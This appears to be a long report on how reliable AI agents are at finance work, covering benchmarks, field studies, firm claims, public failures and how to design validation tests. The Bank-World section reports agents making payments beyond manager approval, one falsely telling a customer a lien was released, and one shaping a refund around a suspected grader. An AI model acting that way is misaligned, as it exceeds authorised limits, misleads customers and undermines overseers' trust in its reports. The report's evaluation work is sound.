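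Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. These tasks are research, not accounting, and another employer might be easier to satisfy. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand, even though the two are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. That gap is a good reason not to choose a model from a general ranking.

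### Acting in a bank's systems

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, Arcanum Labs, October 2026) tested agents that could move money in two simulated banks. Its 50 tasks include paying off loans, refunding fees and releasing collateral. Half are single assignments, and in the other half the agent works with a simulated bank manager who supplies information, approves payments and sometimes changes the instructions.

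Four models attempted each task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. A full pass is an attempt that meets every requirement, and pass^8 here means the share of tasks on which all eight attempts were full passes.

| Model | Single assignment: full passes | Single assignment: pass^8 | With manager: full passes | With manager: pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |
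| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 24% | 44% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |

These figures are imprecise because each half has only 25 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.1 Sol's 55% runs from 39.5% to 70%. The models differ more clearly in consistency. Working with the manager, Grok 4.7 passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but none every time, while GPT-6.1 Sol passed only 14 at least once but five every time.

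In one task, the agent divides a partnership's assets between Ava, Ben and Cora, who own 40%, 35% and 25%. The assets are $40,000 in cash, $19,000 in securities that the partners have already received, and a $275 unpaid debt that Ava now has the right to collect. They total $59,275, so Ava's share is $23,710. Subtracting the $7,000 in securities she already has and the $275 she can collect leaves $16,435, which she should receive in cash.

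In 15 of the 32 attempts, the agent left the $275 out and divided $59,000 instead.

| Partner | Share of $59,275 | Already received | Correct payment | Payment made | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | $23,710.00 | $7,275.00 | $16,435.00 | $16,600.00 | +$165.00 |
| Ben | $20,746.25 | $7,200.00 | $13,546.25 | $13,450.00 | −$96.25 |
| Cora | $14,818.75 | $4,800.00 | $10,018.75 | $9,950.00 | −$68.75 |
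| Total | $59,275.00 | $19,275.00 | $40,000.00 | $40,000.00 | $0.00 |

Each partner gets the wrong amount, but the total is exactly $40,000, so a check that only compares the money paid out with the money available would miss the error. Running the task again might not help, because Gemini 4 Argon made this mistake in all eight attempts and Grok 4.7 in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got it right every time.

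All four models did poorly on a refund task. They had to credit a customer for two returned items and charge processing fees of $137.80 and $206.40. In 27 of the 32 attempts, they deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. In most of these attempts, the customer ended up $344.20 short. Each entry looks reasonable on its own, so the error appears only when someone adds the entries together.

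Some agents also made payments that the manager had not approved. Rupawalla examined nine tasks that required the manager's approval before payment. Agents made payments in 255 attempts at these tasks, and 41 of those (16%) broke the approval rules. The agent had no approval in 31 of them, paid more than the approved amount in five, and paid $20.47 less than the approved amount in the other five. In one case, Gemini 4 Argon identified a revised request as still pending but transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650. Gemini 4 Argon broke the rules in 17 of 64 attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61. Grok 4.7 did not break them in any of its 67 attempts, although it had the lowest rate of full passes on single assignments.

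Agents often made the right decision and then didn't finish the work. On single assignments, they reached the correct main decision in 574 attempts but left required actions undone in 173 (30%) of them. This also happened in tasks with the manager. In one, the agent had to hold back some funds and then arrange for the bank to verify who should receive them. GPT-6.1 Sol arranged the verification in all eight attempts, but Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only one. A forgotten follow-up usually does less harm than an unauthorised payment, if somebody notices it.

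Other agents reported work as finished when it wasn't. In a task about the sale of a truck, the agent had to repay the loan and have the bank release its claim on the vehicle. In one attempt, Grok 4.7 told the customer that the bank had released the claim, when the agent had only asked a colleague to do so. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the money correctly in all eight attempts at this task but accurately described the status of the release in only four. GPT-6.1 Sol described the status accurately every time but divided the money correctly only twice.

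### Partial credit and full passes

Many of these tests report both an average score that includes partial credit and the share of work that is fully correct. The two can differ widely. The table shows the leading results for each.

| Test | With partial credit | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-World, single assignments | 64% | 55% |
| Bank-World, with manager | 54% | 44% |
| Finance Agent, version 2 | 58% | Just under 46% |
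| APEX-Accounting | 56% | 21.5% at least once in eight attempts |
| MBABench-2.0 | 90% (Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code) | 16% (GPT-6 Astra in Codex) |

The gap between the share of requirements an agent meets and the share of tasks it fully completes depends largely on the number of requirements per task, because errors compound across requirements much as they do across the steps of a task. An agent that meets 95% of requirements on average might fully complete only about half of the tasks that have 14 requirements.

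Tests also differ in how they award partial credit. In Bank-World, an attempt that breaks a mandatory rule scores zero, however good the rest is, so few attempts get middling scores. On MBABench-2.0, Poeltl and colleagues note that an agent could score around 50% by returning the original workbook unchanged, since much of the score is for layout and structure, which makes a score of 90% less impressive than it sounds.

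The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. On Bank-World's single assignments, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (51% against 44%) but fewer full passes (38.5% against 42%). Gemini earned partial credit in 28 attempts and Opus in four. On these figures, a firm whose staff will finish the work might prefer Gemini, since a half-finished reconciliation can save an accountant time, but only full passes count if nobody will review the result.

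A full pass can also be too strict a standard. A workbook can fail on MBABench-2.0 because its dates are hard to change, even if every number is right. That flaw would matter for a forecast that colleagues update every quarter, but hardly at all for a calculation someone needs once.

### How the harness changes the results

The same model can do much better in one product than in another. On MBABench-2.0, the pass rates of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 varied considerably between harnesses, but their numerical accuracy was about the same across the commercial harnesses. The harness mostly affected how usable the workbook was. For example, the models more often left out the notes and sources a reviewer needs when they ran in Excel add-ins than when they ran in the companies' own web applications.

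Benchek and colleagues found that the harness had a smaller effect in accounting. They compared a simple harness with one modelled on Ramp's, which blocks repeated actions and lets the agent delegate parts of a task. The average score rose by only 1.2 percentage points, and only Grok 4.5's gain, 7.5 points, was larger than chance could explain. This fits the finding that these models' errors are mostly in reasoning. The researchers marked only the final answer, so they would not have detected the layout differences that separated harnesses on MBABench-2.0.

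The budget made a much larger difference. With a limit of $1 per task, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8%, because it often reached the limit before it could answer. With a limit of $50, it scored 55.2% at an average cost of $32.36. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.2% with the $1 limit and about 52% with the $50 limit, at an average cost of $5.25 with the higher limit. A firm that sets a low spending limit may therefore find that a tool performs far below its published score.

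A harness can also prevent some errors. Bank-World's software let agents make payments without approval, but a bank could program its own to refuse any payment that doesn't match an approved amount and recipient. That would have prevented all 41 approval failures. The double fees and the wrong partnership payments might still have gone through, because an approver who saw a correct total could easily have approved them.

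### Why these scores are not error rates in use

Test designers choose hard tasks on purpose, since a test that every model passes can't rank them. Benchek and colleagues kept the invented companies whose tasks three leading models had done badly on. About half the tasks in MBABench-2.0 come from its two hardest groups. Most of a finance department's work is more routine, so a score of 55% on Bank-World does not mean that a bank would find errors in 45% of an agent's work. A tool that fails to value a company may still read invoices almost perfectly.

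Strict marking lowers scores further, and the official answer is sometimes debatable. In an example that Vals AI published, the question was whether the health insurer Centene owed its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. The expected answer was no for both years. One model answered that the company as a whole owed nothing but that some of its plans owed rebates, and cited a news report of $87.5 million in rebates from a Centene subsidiary in Missouri. It lost marks for both years and scored 60%. An analyst might well have found its answer more useful than a plain no.

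The people in these tests are also simulated or missing. Benchek and colleagues left out tasks that required a person's involvement, so their results don't show whether an agent would ask a question when an accountant would. The manager in Bank-World is partly a language model and can behave oddly. In one attempt at the truck task, the agent put the leftover money into the customer's current account without asking how the customer wanted it divided, and the manager told it to leave the money there. Rupawalla counts this as a fault in the simulation, though a real manager might also have missed the mistake.

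Most of the agents also worked without the preparation a firm would give them, such as examples of past work, rules for particular suppliers or a list of known exceptions. Those in MBABench-2.0 did get a set of house rules. Misread instructions caused 44% of the numerical failures on that test, so clearer instructions might prevent some of them. But Poeltl and colleagues had already revised their instructions repeatedly to remove ambiguities, so rewording them further may not help much.

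Other features of the tests could make the agents look better than they would be in use. A real company's records contain duplicates, missing files and outdated notes that no designer planned. Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. During the development of Bank-World, Gemini had to refund a customer $204. It considered making one payment, but made two because it assumed a grader would look for two. The refund was still correct, but Gemini had not based its decision on the customer's needs.

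Few of the tests include a human score for comparison. Poeltl and colleagues report none, and people might also do badly, since many real spreadsheets contain errors. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a guide from a company that sells AI for financial research, does include a human score. On Deep FinResearch Bench, which grades complete research reports on a four-point scale, professional analysts scored 2.84, well short of perfect, and AI scored 2.31.

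Even if a firm's own results were as poor as these, the tool might still be worth using for long tasks. Suppose an analyst who costs $100 an hour takes ten hours to build a spreadsheet. An agent's attempt costs $30, close to the average in MBABench-2.0, and the analyst needs two hours to review it. If the workbook is unacceptable, the analyst starts from scratch. The agent saves money if more than 23% of its workbooks are acceptable. At 16%, the average cost is $1,070, compared with $1,000 without the agent. At 45%, it falls to $780. The calculation assumes that the analyst recognises every bad workbook, but the checker in the invoice example misses one error in five.

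## What has happened where the tools are in use

Evidence from live use should be a better guide to reliability than benchmarks, but most of it measures how many people use a tool and how long each job takes, because firms' systems already record this. To count errors, somebody has to work out the right answer for a sample of finished jobs, and few firms do this or publish the results.

### Field studies of staff who use AI

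Researchers have compared people with and without AI tools in customer service, accounting and central banking. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied an assistant that suggested replies to staff answering customers' messages about returns and refunds at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied accountants whose software could sort transactions and summarise contracts. Marsal and Perkowski (2025), in *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, gave employees of the National Bank of Slovakia tasks that resembled office work.

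| Study | Sample | Comparison | Speed | Errors or quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | 5,940 support staff, 2.56 million chats | Random access to the tool | Chats 1.1% shorter | No change in how many customers came back with the same problem |
| Choi and Xie | 277 accountants, records of 79 firms | Users and non-users, by their own choice | Monthly accounts ready 7.5 days sooner | Ledgers 12% more detailed; better accuracy in a small pilot experiment |
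| Marsal and Perkowski | Central bank employees | Random access to the tool | Faster for most people | Better work from most people |

Alibaba's trial ran for four weeks in early 2024. Staff could send the tool's suggestions with one click, edit them or ignore them, and on an average day they used the tool in about 29% of their chats. Averages across all chats therefore understate its effect in the chats where staff used it. If the tool made no difference to the other chats, the average saving of 5.7 seconds per chat amounts to about 20 seconds for each chat in which staff used it. Ni and colleagues tested that assumption on staff who had the tool but never used it, and found no significant change in their results.

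Customers served by staff with the tool gave slightly higher ratings, by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. But about 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days, and the tool did not reduce that share. These returns are the study's closest measure of error, so a manager who looked only at ratings and speed would have overestimated how many problems the tool solved. A bank customer may likewise be pleased with a quick, courteous answer that is wrong.

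The accounting results need more caution, because the accountants chose whether to use AI. Users supported 55% more clients a week than non-users, but well-organised accountants may have been keener to try the software and would have had more clients anyway. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's summary, adds that nearly all the accountants surveyed were customers of the software company that took part in the research. The most extensive users spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry, which is believable for software that enters data but is also only a correlation.

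Choi and Xie mainly measured quality by the number of different accounts in the ledger. A more detailed ledger is more useful if the entries are right, but a tool that scattered transactions across the wrong accounts would also raise that number. In the pilot experiment, which is better evidence on errors, participants randomly assigned AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately than the rest.

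Experience mattered in all three studies, but in different ways. At Alibaba, the staff with the lowest ratings gained the most, while the top fifth got worse, with lower ratings and more customers coming back. The top fifth used the tool less than their colleagues and were more sceptical of it, so blind trust probably doesn't explain the decline. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted how these staff handled several chats at once, since they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly.

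Experienced accountants gained more from AI than less experienced ones. According to CFO Dive, experienced accountants tended to step in when the software reported low confidence, whereas less experienced ones sometimes relied on it anyway or ignored good suggestions. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions on uncertain transactions. At the Slovak central bank, AI mostly improved the quality of less skilled employees' work and the speed of more skilled employees' work. A firm that tries a tool with one group of employees should therefore not expect the same result from others.

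Marsal and Perkowski also found that AI helped less with routine tasks than with non-routine ones. This is discouraging for finance departments, which mostly hope to automate routine work. But the tasks were set for the experiment, and writing a better memo with AI doesn't imply that a department using it will make fewer wrong payments.

Some tools play no direct part in answering customers. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) examines a financial services company that used AI to assess its call-centre staff and guide their training. Calls became 10% shorter. An error by this tool would lead to poor training advice, which a supervisor can correct before it costs anyone money.

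Better evidence from banks is coming. *Generative AI and Productivity in the Global South*, a trial that runs from September 2026 to December 2027, gives an AI tool to loan officers in one branch of each of 40 matched pairs at a commercial bank. It will measure how the loans perform, so it can detect bad decisions that looked reasonable at the time. *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations* (Castro et al., 2026) is measuring the quality of loan officers' credit assessments at a bank where everyone has the AI tool and half the branches also have a colleague who helps others use it. In *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (Roldan Mones, 2026), more than 700 relationship managers at the Spanish bank BBVA all keep their AI tools, and about half receive three hours of training. Its outcomes include sales, customer satisfaction and the time internal processes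 take, but not a direct count of errors.

### What firms publish about their own tools

Nearly all the impressive numbers that banks and payment companies publish about AI measure use or speed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) collects several from the US bank BNY, the Singaporean bank DBS and the payments company Stripe. Bank of America's figure comes from CMOtech, and the Canadian bank TD's comes from *TD's AI virtual assistant leads to 12% drop in call center volume* (Trivedi, 2025). The last column of the table gives a number that would be better evidence of reliability.

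| Firm | What it reports | What would show reliability |
|---|---|---|
| BNY | 20,000 employees building agents; over 125 AI uses in operation | Share of the agents' finished work that someone had to correct |
| DBS | Agents that draft credit assessments for about 1,500 employees | Share of drafts with a material error, before and after review |
| Stripe | Over 1,300 code changes by agents accepted each week | Share of proposed changes rejected, and share of accepted ones later reversed |
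| Bank of America | Calls nearly a minute shorter with an AI assistant for staff | Share of callers who got the right answer |
| TD | 12% fewer calls | Share of customers whose problem was solved without a call |

Stripe's figure comes closest to measuring quality, because a person reviewed every change before it was accepted. But the figure is hard to judge without knowing how many changes were reviewed, since 1,300 accepted changes would be a much better result out of 1,400 than out of 10,000. A fall in customer calls is even harder to interpret, because customers also stop calling when they give up.

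Wider industry surveys show a similar preference for internal work. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that four of the five most common uses were back-office functions, and that 79% of firms were at least piloting process automation. It also found that 53% of firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI yet described their use of generative and agentic AI as highly mature. A firm's description of its own maturity is therefore weak evidence that it has tested anything thoroughly. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) found that more than 80% of firms were adopting AI to some degree, that 52% were experimenting with agents, and that the benefits so far were mainly in efficiency.

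Banks have been slower to let AI decide alone. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, only 2% of the AI uses that firms reported made decisions fully autonomously. PYMNTS's *Bank of America Equips Customer Service Reps With Gen AI* quotes a report that financial firms seem to deploy AI where "the consequences of error are manageable". If so, a low number of known disasters is partly due to firms choosing tasks cautiously.

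The restrictions on agents are the clearest example. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents in live or pilot use and on survey responses about 86 deployed systems, with finance among the most common fields. In 68% of the surveyed systems, an agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Some of the interviewed teams' agents could read a company's systems but not change them. Others worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the real system, until their changes had passed checks.

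Few of these teams could measure an error rate. Fifteen of the 20 had no benchmark and relied on expert opinion, user feedback and comparisons between versions. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with the software or people that did the job before. Two of the teams used a language model to score the agent's answers, then sent experts the low-scoring answers and a sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, the experts would not have seen wrong answers that the model had scored highly.

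Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through professional contacts and interviewed teams whose agents had reached users, so the interviews leave out abandoned projects. Their data date from 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. But a firm that now lets an agent run for 50 steps can't rely on the good record of agents that stopped after five.

### Surveys of errors that got through

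In September 2026, Macabacus, which sells software for building and checking financial models and presentations, published a survey about AI errors. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that 62% of respondents believed such an error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The title overstates this result, because the respondents were individuals, not firms, and some of the errors may have reached only internal decision-makers. Almost half of the 62%, or about 29% of all respondents, chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed", so they were reporting a suspicion.

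The sample is also a problem. Macabacus's press release *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026) says that the survey drew on the company's 75,000 users but doesn't say how many replied. People who have had trouble with AI may have been more willing to answer. Macabacus also has an interest in the result because it sells a remedy for such errors.

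Even a perfect sample would not be enough to calculate an error rate from the 62%, because the calculation also requires knowing how much work each person did. Suppose everyone produces 200 pieces of work a year with AI, and errors are independent. If about 0.48% of the finished pieces contain an error, 62% of people will let at least one through. If everyone produces only 20 pieces a year, the same 62% implies an error rate of about 4.7%. A firm might accept the lower rate for client presentations but reject the higher one.

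The survey is more useful on the cost of checking. Randall reports that 85% of respondents spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated work before it went to a client. For an analyst who costs $100 an hour, that is at least $50 per document. If the check catches 80% of errors and an error costs $5,000, it pays for itself only when more than 1.25% of documents contain an error. On current evidence, checking is probably worth the money for most client documents, but it might not be for a routine internal chart.

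Accountants see the results when people act on chatbot advice that nobody has checked. In a survey of 500 British accountants and bookkeepers by the software company Dext, half the firms had seen clients lose money by relying on tax or financial advice from general chatbots, according to Accountancy Age's *AI ‘slop’ in the books* (2026). Again, there is no count of how often clients relied on such advice. A practice with 300 clients would be included in that half even if only one of them had lost money, and clients who got good advice from a chatbot had no reason to mention it.

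### Failures that became public

In 2025, Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the Australian government on a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited academic works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

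This failure mainly damaged Deloitte's reputation, and looking up each reference would have prevented much of it. It was discovered because the report was public and a specialist read the footnotes. The same fault in an internal credit memo might have gone unnoticed for years.

The Swedish bank Klarna had a slower failure. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer chats in a month, two thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna stopped relying on AI alone in 2025, after customer satisfaction had dropped, according to *Banking Chat AI in 2026*, a page by CallSphere, which sells chat agents. It kept the assistant but began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. The 2.3 million chats were real, but the figure measured only volume, and the drop in satisfaction emerged later.

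In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs, and let the staff stay. Whether or not the system's answers were accurate, the bank had misjudged how much work would be left for people. Any firm that counts the savings before it has measured the results runs the same risk.

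A company can be liable when its own chatbot misleads someone, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, but customers may have to pay for mistakes made by agents they bring themselves. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected customers' personal AI agents at work inside accounts. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that under terms the US bank Wells Fargo introduced on November 24, 2026, customers bear the consequences of what their agents do in online banking, even when the agent makes a mistake. Several other large US banks have recently tightened their terms too. A business that plans to give an agent access to its bank account should check who would bear the loss, because this affects the cost of an error in the calculation.

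### Software rewrites and the value of automatic checks

Programmers have had the most striking successes with AI on long, demanding work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

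Both companies stand to gain from such stories. Anthropic makes Claude and owns Bun, and GitHub sells Copilot. Still, people use the programs, so the results are more than a demonstration.

Mistakes in software are easier to catch automatically than mistakes in most office work. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, immediately rejects many kinds of mistake, and automatic tests then check whether the program does what it should. A rewrite is especially easy to test because engineers can compare its results with the old program's. Bun's tests are mostly written in JavaScript and TypeScript, so engineers can run the same tests on the old and new versions. An agent can make thousands of mistakes and still deliver a good program if the tests expose them and it keeps correcting them.

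Pan and colleagues also found that coding agents were a rare case in which teams could verify results quickly. An agent that handles insurance approvals gets no such quick feedback, and its mistakes may appear only later, as financial losses or delays for patients. Automatic checks therefore explain much of the rewrites' success, though the models also had to be good enough to use the feedback. Tests also miss faults that nobody thought to check for, so the number of faults users report in the following months would be better evidence than the number of days saved.

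Some financial tasks have checks of this kind. Accountants, for example, have reconciled their books to bank statements for centuries, and the comparison is easy to automate. The checks below vary in strength, and each lets some errors through.

| Task | Automatic check | Error that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Recording bank transactions | The ledger balance agrees with the bank balance | The right amount in the wrong expense account |
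| Approving supplier invoices | The quantity and price agree with the order and the delivery record | A wrong price that is also in the order |
| Paying suppliers | The bank details agree with the approved supplier record | A second payment for an invoice that arrived twice under different numbers |
| Calculating loan costs | A separate calculator gives the same result | A fee missing from the figures given to both |
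| Moving accounts to new software | The old and new systems give the same balances for past months | A situation that did not arise in those months |
| Summarising a contract | Every quoted clause appears in the contract | An important clause left out |
| Answering customers | None that covers the whole answer | A wrong answer that the customer believes |

A reconciliation is usually a weaker check than a good set of software tests because it tests only a total, which can be right when the entries are wrong, as in the partnership case from Bank-World. A firm can strengthen it by also comparing individual payments, recipients and dates. Moving accounts to new software is the closest match to rewriting Bun, because the firm can run both systems on the same months and investigate every difference.

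Automatic checks can also make human ones unnecessary. Suppose the invoice tool has an error rate of 2%, and comparing each invoice with its order catches 70% of the errors at almost no cost. That leaves an error rate of 0.6%, just below the 0.625% at which a human check becomes worth its cost. Ignoring the work on the flagged invoices, the firm would spend $25,000 a month if no one checked the rest and $25,800 if someone did, compared with $37,000 if it relied on a person alone. In practice the person would probably catch fewer than 80% of the remaining errors, since the obvious ones would already be gone, which strengthens the case for spending the money on better automatic checks.

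### Why the public record is misleading

Firms publicise their successes and newspapers report failures, so the same tool can look excellent or terrible depending on the source. If the invoice firm's tool had an error rate of 0.3% and nobody checked its work, it would get about 360 of the year's 120,000 invoices wrong. The firm could truthfully announce that it had saved $804,000 compared with using clerks. A newspaper could accurately describe the worst of the 360 errors without mentioning that the clerks would have made about 600.

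PYMNTS reports that Erica, Bank of America's assistant for customers, averages more than 58 million interactions a month, but this figure includes interactions that didn't help the customer. *AI Chatbots in Banking Apps Resolve Blocked Payments Just 11% of the Time* (FF News, 2026) reports that chatbots had resolved only 11.4% of payment problems in a study by the payments company DECTA, which combined a survey of 1,506 consumers with 159,600 app store reviews of European banking and payment apps. People seldom write a review because a chatbot answered a simple question, so reviews overrepresent difficult problems and angry customers.

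Some failures appear in neither kind of figure. The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* (2026) found that vulnerable customers were more than three times as likely as others to leave a banking or payment task unfinished because a digital or AI tool had not worked for them. If they don't complain, the bank sees only an abandoned session. A tool that works well on average could therefore exclude the people who most need help, and a firm would have to compare completion rates between customer groups to find out.

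The best studies also describe old tools. Alibaba's trial used models from early 2024, and Choi and Xie ran their surveys in November 2024 and March 2025. Today's models make fewer mistakes on the same work, so those results look pessimistic. But firms respond to better models by giving them harder tasks and more freedom, and neither study measured the effect of that.

A buyer can get useful evidence from live use by asking a supplier's existing customers how many jobs the tool attempted, how many a person corrected before they took effect, and how many errors came to light afterwards. Suppose a customer reports 10,000 invoices, 160 corrections before payment, and 15 wrong payments that suppliers pointed out later. The known errors affect 1.75% of invoices. But if the person who checked the invoices caught only 80% of the errors, there were 200 in all, and 25 wrong payments remain undiscovered.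 The customer could estimate how many errors the checker missed by having someone else recheck a random sample of the invoices that passed.

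## Testing a tool on the firm's own work

Figures from another customer reflect that customer's suppliers, instructions and records, so a firm still has to measure its own error rate. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) have validated AI applications at financial institutions. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, they argue against approving any such application on benchmark scores alone, because the scores can't show whether a particular firm's deployment finds the right document or passes a doubtful case to a person. To find out, the firm can test the tool on past cases whose right answers it can establish, then run it for a while alongside the staff who do the work now.

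### The procedure

The table shows how the invoice firm might test whether its tool could work without a checker.

| Step | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define one finished piece of work | One invoice, from its arrival to a payment ready for release |
| 2. Define an error that matters | A wrong recipient, account, amount, currency or due date, a duplicate payment, or a breach of the tool's permissions |
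| 3. Draw past cases at random | 760 invoices from the last twelve months, drawn from the full list |
| 4. Add rare and costly cases | 100 invoices with changed bank details, 50 credit notes and 50 duplicates, reported separately |
| 5. Establish the right answers | Two clerks work out each payment separately and settle any differences |
| 6. Fix the pass mark | At most one error in the 760, and no payment to a wrong account among the added cases |
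| 7. Run every case several times | The first run counts towards the pass mark, and four more show how consistent the tool is |
| 8. Vary the wording and format | The same invoices with reworded instructions, other date formats, and scans in place of digital files |
| 9. Run the tool beside the staff | One month of new invoices, with the tool unable to post or pay anything |

A firm has to define what counts as an error, including in awkward cases, before anyone sees the results. Payzun and colleagues suggest writing down what counts as correct, acceptable, incomplete and unsafe for each use, and when the tool should pass a case to a person. The firm also has to decide how strictly to check the form of the tool's output. Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, found that a test that only checks that a file exists is too lenient, while one that compares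 files character by character fails good work because the rows are in a different order. Milsom's tests recomputed the totals from the source files and ignored row order unless the instructions specified it.

Old payment records are a poor answer key because they can contain clerks' mistakes. If clerks get 0.5% of invoices wrong, about four of the 760 recorded payments will be wrong, and a flawless tool would fail a test that allows only one mismatch. Having two clerks each redo all 760 at $6 per invoice costs about $9,100. That is less than the firm would save in a month by dropping the check if the tool's true error rate is 0.3%.

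Staff who choose "typical" invoices for a test tend to choose tidy ones. In the earlier example of confidence scores, the tool got 14% of its 1,000 least certain invoices wrong but only 0.67% of the other 9,000. A sample that left out those 1,000 would give an error rate of 0.67%, when the true rate is 2%. Drawing the sample at random from the full list prevents this.

A random sample contains few rare cases, however. If one invoice in 200 comes with changed bank details, 760 random invoices will include only about four, so the firm needs to add more of them to the test. Suppose it adds 100 and the tool gets five wrong. The firm receives about 50 such invoices a month, so it should expect an average of 2.5 errors. If each costs $5,000, that is $12,500 a month, half of what all errors together would cost at the 0.625% threshold. Yet these errors add only 0.025 percentage points to the overall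 error rate. Mixing the added cases into the random sample would also be misleading, because it would make a rare problem look common.

The firm needs to set the pass mark before testing because people find reasons to excuse errors once they have seen them. Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. A tool whose true error rate is exactly 0.625% has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the firm tries ten such tools, or ten versions of the instructions, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Once someone has rewritten the instructions to fix the errors in a set of invoices, the next test needs new invoices, because the instructions have been adjusted to suit the old ones.

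A firm can check a tool's consistency by running it several times on the same invoice, but the extra runs don't enlarge the sample. If none of a hundred invoices uses a layout that the tool misreads, running each one five times will still miss the problem. Rupawalla allowed for repeated runs in Bank-World by grouping the eight attempts at each task when calculating the margins of error.

Variations in wording matter because staff won't all phrase a request as the test designer did. Milsom gave an agent two versions of the same tasks, one that briefly described the goal and one that specified the sources, the steps and the format of the result. The agent, which used the now outdated GPT-4o, generally did better with the detailed version. A firm that tests with carefully written instructions and then lets everyone write their own won't have measured how well the tool works in everyday use.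 Payzun and colleagues recommend testing with paraphrases and invented edge cases, but warn that altering a case can distort its meaning, so somebody should check that the expected answer is still correct.

### How many cases a test needs

If a tool's error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)^n. After such a clean run, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is the highest rate that would still produce one 5% of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or very nearly 3/n. A clean run of 100 cases therefore supports a claim that the error rate is below about 3%, and a clean run of 1,000 supports a claim that it is below about 0.3%.

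If the tool makes a few errors, the firm needs more cases to support the same claim. The table gives the approximate number of cases needed for each threshold from the earlier examples. The last column shows how likely a good tool (one with an error rate of half the threshold) is to pass.

| Errors in the test | Invoices with a checker (7.375%) | Invoices unchecked (0.625%) | Wire transfers unchecked (0.005%) | Chance that a good tool passes |
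|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 cases | 480 cases | 60,000 cases | 22% |
| At most 1 | 63 | 760 | 95,000 | 31% |
| At most 5 | 140 | 1,700 | 210,000 | 57% |
| At most 10 | 230 | 2,700 | 340,000 | 77% |

The smallest test is cheap, but a tool that is good enough to pass will usually fail it. A firm that expects the tool to be only moderately better than the threshold should plan for one of the larger tests, or it may pay for an uninformative test.

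A tool that fails the test for unchecked work may still be usable if the firm keeps its checker. A tool with an error rate of 2% would make about 15 errors in the 760 invoices, far too many to pass. But that result would put the upper limit on its error rate at about 3%, well below the 7.375% that the firm can tolerate with a checker.

The upper limit applies only to the kind of work the firm sampled. If the sample came from last year's invoices, the limit covers last year's suppliers and layouts. A new subsidiary with invoices in another language would need its own test.

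### Why testing can't support very low error rates

A firm that makes 200 large wire transfers a month would take 25 years to make 60,000. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced the same problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. To see one failure, testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years on average, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years.

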